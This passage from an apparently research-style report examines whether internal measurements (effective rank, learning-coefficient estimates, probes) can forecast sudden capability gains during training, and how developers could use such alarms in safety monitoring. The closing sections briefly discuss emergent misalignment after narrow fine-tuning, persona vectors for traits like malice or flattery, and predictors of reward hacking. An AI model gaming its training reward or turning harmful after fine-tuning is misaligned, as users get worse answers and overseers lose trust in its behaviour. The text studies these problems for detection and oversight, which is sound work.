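The proportion was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84.3% of the way from the start of training to the jump, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. The median puts the forecast jump at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe found this pattern after looking at the data, then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five runs with a new step size. All five jumps fell inside the interval.

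This rule works better for new settings but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts a jump between about steps 6,100 and 7,500. That range is nearly as wide as the spread of jumps in the original 30 runs, so at familiar settings the rule adds little to what can be predicted from the settings alone. It is mainly useful for runs with settings that nobody has tried. Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way to the jump, or whether the fraction would be the same for other abilities.

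### Signals that failed on grokking

Howe also applied the scoring rules to 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before generalisation, and raised no false alarms in the blocked runs.

The forecaster stopped working when the training method changed. In some of Howe's runs, an intervention held the weight norm at values where ordinary networks never generalised. An alarm based on the norm then had a median lead of zero, and the combined forecaster also failed because it used the norm to avoid false alarms. A probe for the content of the task kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms.

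On modular arithmetic, no signal kept false alarms within the 5% limit. Some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps, so an internal structure that looks nearly complete may not lead to generalisation.

The failure most relevant to compression involved a spectral probe that needed no labels, so researchers could use it without knowing which ability to look for. It initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in new blocked runs. It had mostly detected which runs Howe had intervened on rather than which ones were about to generalise.

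### Was any successful signal a measure of compression?

Two methods have given usable predictions of when a jump will happen, both for induction heads. The training settings give an estimate before the run starts, and the growth of a previous-token head refines it for a particular network. Neither the settings nor the head's attention score measures compression. The score rises as the network builds a new component. Xu's signal, which gives early warning of a jump but doesn't predict when it will happen, measures curvature.

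The measures of compression were worse at forecasting jumps. Effective rank also collapsed early in networks that never gained the ability, and the LLC has so far followed jumps but not predicted their timing. Howe's spectral probe, perhaps the measure most similar to effective rank that has been fully tested, failed its test.

Mehendale and Chopra found a drop in the rank of the weights that is a better candidate for forecasting a jump, because it was much larger in networks that generalised. But the drop began only after test accuracy had started to rise, so anyone with a test set could already have seen the jump starting.

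A fall in complexity may still accompany a useful precursor. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the LLC fell while previous-token heads strengthened. To use that fall as a warning sign, researchers would have to show that it does not occur in networks that cannot form induction heads, and that it improves on forecasts made from the previous-token heads alone.

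## What can internal measurements contribute to monitoring a training run?

A company training a large model tests it for dangerous abilities only occasionally, so a sudden gain can happen between two tests. If the company tests each time the computation spent on the run has quadrupled, with the last test at the end, the gap before the last test covers three quarters of the run. If it tests at every doubling, that gap still covers half. A gain that takes 1% of training fits within either gap. Sudden gains in useful abilities are also a problem, because a company might stop training shortly before one appears.

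The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its misalignment assessment is limited partly because relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Longer training is one form of scale, so the concern also applies within a run. Internal measurements could show when an extra test is worthwhile.

### How often developers have to test

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. All but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA cover the timing or frequency of evaluations, which typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment. Timing matters most when a capability requires safeguards before release. Under the OpenAI framework that METR quotes, for example, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development,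 whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Anthropic has since replaced the version METR examined. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These dates depend on the calendar and on deployment, so a half-trained model that nobody is using yet would not trigger any of them.

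The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The code sets no interval, so companies can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or other criteria, but they have to justify their choice. They must also complete a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

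Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* quotes a version of the code that suggests an assessment at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. The measure on trigger points in the final code gives no such figure, so the quotation probably comes from a draft.

Internal signals play a small role in these texts. Under the European Commission code, evaluation teams should have access to a model's activations and gradients where appropriate. Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works inside, in its alignment assessments once AI can automate much of AI research. Those assessments examine how a model tends to behave, not when it gained an ability. Neither the code's examples of trigger points nor Anthropic's rules on when to report include a change in an internal measure, but the code's list is open, so a company could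 add such a change as a trigger point.

For risks with defined tiers, the code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Internal measurements could inform this estimate but could not replace tests of ability, because the code requires companies to define the tiers by what models can do.

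### Watching for a change

Barez and colleagues set out a workflow for studying a training run, in which researchers detect a transition, measure the internal structures behind it, attribute it to particular components, and explain why it happened. A company could adapt this to a run in progress by logging measures that take little compute at every checkpoint, running extra behavioural tests when one of them changes, and then looking for the mechanism.

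Logging internal measurements takes little computation. Suppose the company runs 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each through the model at every checkpoint, or 5 million tokens in total. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, so this is equivalent to training on about 1.7 million tokens. Large runs often process several million tokens per training step, so one measurement takes less computation than one step. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the measurements add less than 0.1% to the run's computation. The activations can be used to calculate the effective rank of every layer. The same pass can also provide the log-probability of the right answers to test questions, a baseline that an internal measure must outperform to be useful.

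Estimating the LLC takes much more computation, because the sampler has to calculate many gradients at each checkpoint. Barez and colleagues describe a version that measures the complexity of one attention head at a time. It can reveal that a head is specialising even if researchers don't know what to look for, but so far they have used it only on toy models.

A global measure that takes little compute can easily miss a gain. If a representation uses 1,000 directions equally and a new ability adds one more of the same strength, the effective rank rises from 1,000 to 1,001. Differences between samples of text could hide a change that small. The total loss has the same weakness, so logging many narrower measures works better, such as the loss on particular kinds of text and the attention patterns of individual heads. Researchers can combine these with a hidden Markov model, which treats training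 as a sequence of a few unobserved phases and estimates when each one begins. But tracking more measures raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Testing after an alarm

A useful alarm goes off before the model has the ability, so the first behavioural tests will find nothing, just as they would after a false alarm. The company therefore has to keep testing for as long as the ability might still appear. If the ratio that Howe found for induction heads also held for other abilities, which is unknown, the company would need to test from about step 111,000 to step 136,000 after an alarm at step 100,000.

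Fine-tuning might give an earlier answer. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the ability then appeared in less capable models than it otherwise would. They could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation by measuring how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. After an alarm, a company could similarly fine-tune a copy of the latest checkpoint to see whether it learns the suspected ability unusually fast. This requires extra training and a specific ability to test for. It could also work without an internal alarm, so it is an alternative to internal measurements as well as a way to follow them up.

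Behavioural tests also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing it. Jones and colleagues take a small sample of queries, find those most likely to produce the behaviour, and use them to estimate the risk across up to 1,000 times as many queries.

Automated tests can run while training continues, but a thorough evaluation takes longer. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company that did this after every alarm would have to pause the run repeatedly or accept results about a model that had already changed.

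### Finding the mechanism and responding

To find the mechanism, researchers can compare the checkpoints before and after a change, identify the components that changed most, and intervene on them. This work requires specialists, and they can't predict how long it will take. It is hardest when an ability appears for the first time, because researchers usually work backward from the finished mechanism to derive a progress measure, a number that tracks the mechanism as it forms. By the time they can apply the measure to earlier checkpoints, it is too late for a warning.

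Internal measurements can also become less reliable as training continues. Barez and colleagues explain that the directions a network uses for its features drift, so a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. Some components can also take over an algorithm from others while the ability stays the same. A falling probe score may therefore mean that the probe needs retraining, not that the model has lost the feature. A description of the network's structure at the moment of the gain can also go out of date quickly, since the structure may keep changing long after performance has jumped.

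Barez and colleagues propose a loop for acting on what the monitoring finds:

1. Monitor a chosen quantity at every checkpoint.
2. Decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the quantity leaves it.
3. If it does, change the training data or method, or return to an earlier checkpoint and continue differently.
4. Test the model again, and keep checking that the unwanted ability does not come back.

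No published system carries out the whole loop at scale. The repeat tests need to be broad, because changes to the data can have unexpected effects. In one experiment, adding one person's information to the training data made the model memorise about 7.5 times as much of other people's information.

If a company already knows which ability it fears and which texts produce it, it may not need to forecast when the ability will appear, because filtering out those texts works regardless of the timing. O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could keep out proxy knowledge for dangerous biology. Monitoring is more useful for abilities that developers cannot filter out, either because they come from ordinary data or because nobody knows which texts produce them.

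### How many alarms would be right?

A company would need to watch for many abilities, most of which will not appear in a given run. Suppose it watches for 200, of which 10 will appear. Its alarms detect 90% of those and sound falsely for 5% of the rest. That gives 9 true alarms and 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false ones, so slightly more than half the alarms are false. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

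| Abilities that will appear, out of 200 | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1.9 | 83% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |

The 5% false-alarm rate must apply to the whole run. If each alarm had a 5% chance of sounding falsely at every checkpoint, and the checkpoints were independent, about 64% of the abilities that never appear, or about 122 of them, would have set off at least one false alarm after 20 checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the real number would be lower, but the rate for the run could still be far above 5%. With 100 independent checks, the rate per check would have to be about 0.05% to keep the rate for the run at 5%.

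A low false-alarm rate is also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need 59 independent runs in which the ability cannot appear, with no false alarms in any of them. For a rate below 1%, they would need about 300 such runs. They can train that many models only if the models are small.

Alarms that are wrong half the time can still save effort. In a run with 150 checkpoints, testing all 200 abilities at every checkpoint takes 30,000 tests. If the company runs 25 tests after each of the 18.5 expected alarms, it needs about 460. It should also test all 200 abilities at, say, ten fixed checkpoints, because the alarms will miss one of the ten abilities that appear. This brings the total to about 2,500 tests, a twelfth as many. If the company can run every test at every checkpoint anyway, the alarms are useful only for advance warning.

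The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Barez and colleagues cite an argument by Biderman and colleagues that forecasts of whether a model will memorise a particular text should, above all, catch every case. A miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that takes little compute. An extra automated test in the middle of a run also takes little compute. But abandoning a run can waste weeks of training, and an alarm with a 49% chance of being right would rarely justify that without further evidence.

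### Unknown abilities and single runs

The base-rate calculation assumes that every ability on the list has its own alarm. The best alarm so far, for induction heads, works because researchers already knew how those heads form. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model learns to plan a cyberattack, and the list cannot include abilities that nobody has thought of. A global measure such as effective rank needs no list, but the company cannot use it to identify which ability to test for, because a change in it could come from a dangerous ability, a harmless one or a new mixture of training data.

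Open-ended testing is a partial answer. The European code requires it in full evaluations to find unexpected behaviours and "emergent properties". A global signal could show when such testing might be most productive, even if it can't show which ability to test for.

Alarm thresholds can also fail when the training method changes. In Howe's grokking experiments, thresholds fitted on arithmetic didn't work on handwritten digits, and thresholds fitted on digits didn't work on arithmetic. A company that develops a new model usually changes its data, architecture or training settings as well as its size, so results from the last model are an uncertain guide to the next one. A company also usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't see how much the timing varies across random starting points.

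Smaller models help to some extent. Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages in runs with different random seeds, though a few runs differed substantially. Nobody can know beforehand whether a single large run will be one of the exceptions. Nearly all the evidence for early warnings is also retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress, because researchers chose the signal after seeing the change it was supposed to predict.

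### Abrupt changes during fine-tuning

Monitoring has to continue after pretraining, but thresholds chosen for pretraining may no longer work. In the model that Li and colleagues followed, effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during reinforcement learning, so an alarm set to detect a fall could go off because the type of training had changed.

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues identified an abrupt change inside such models during fine-tuning and matched it to an abrupt change in behaviour. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Arnold and Lörch found that the behaviour changed later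 than the peak in the size of the loss gradient would suggest.

An internal measure therefore showed when the change happened, but only roughly. The gradient peaked before the behaviour changed, so the peak could in principle serve as a warning. However, an observer can recognise a peak only once the gradient has started to shrink again. A large gradient also does not show that the model is becoming harmful, and the size of the gradient does not measure compression.

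Other internal signals are more specific. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or a tendency to flatter. Researchers can extract a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. When fine-tuning changes a model's personality, its activations tend to move along the matching vector. Researchers can also project training examples onto the vector before fine-tuning to find those likely to produce the trait. Related features of the activations predict *whether* a fine-tuned model will show emergent misalignment. These measurements are useful for choosing data, but they don't give the step at which the behaviour will change.

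Similar work tries to predict reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training while its answers get worse for users. Barez and colleagues report a predictor that uses several signals, including the variety of the model's outputs and how far the model has drifted during training. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rate the first as riskier 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but if reward hacking is rare, the predictor could still produce more false alarms than true ones.

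Fine-tuning is a better setting than pretraining for developing alarms based on internal measurements, because the runs are usually short enough to repeat with many random seeds, and harmless data can serve as a control. Researchers could measure lead times and false-alarm rates directly, and test whether a fall in effective rank adds any information beyond a persona vector or a simple behavioural test.
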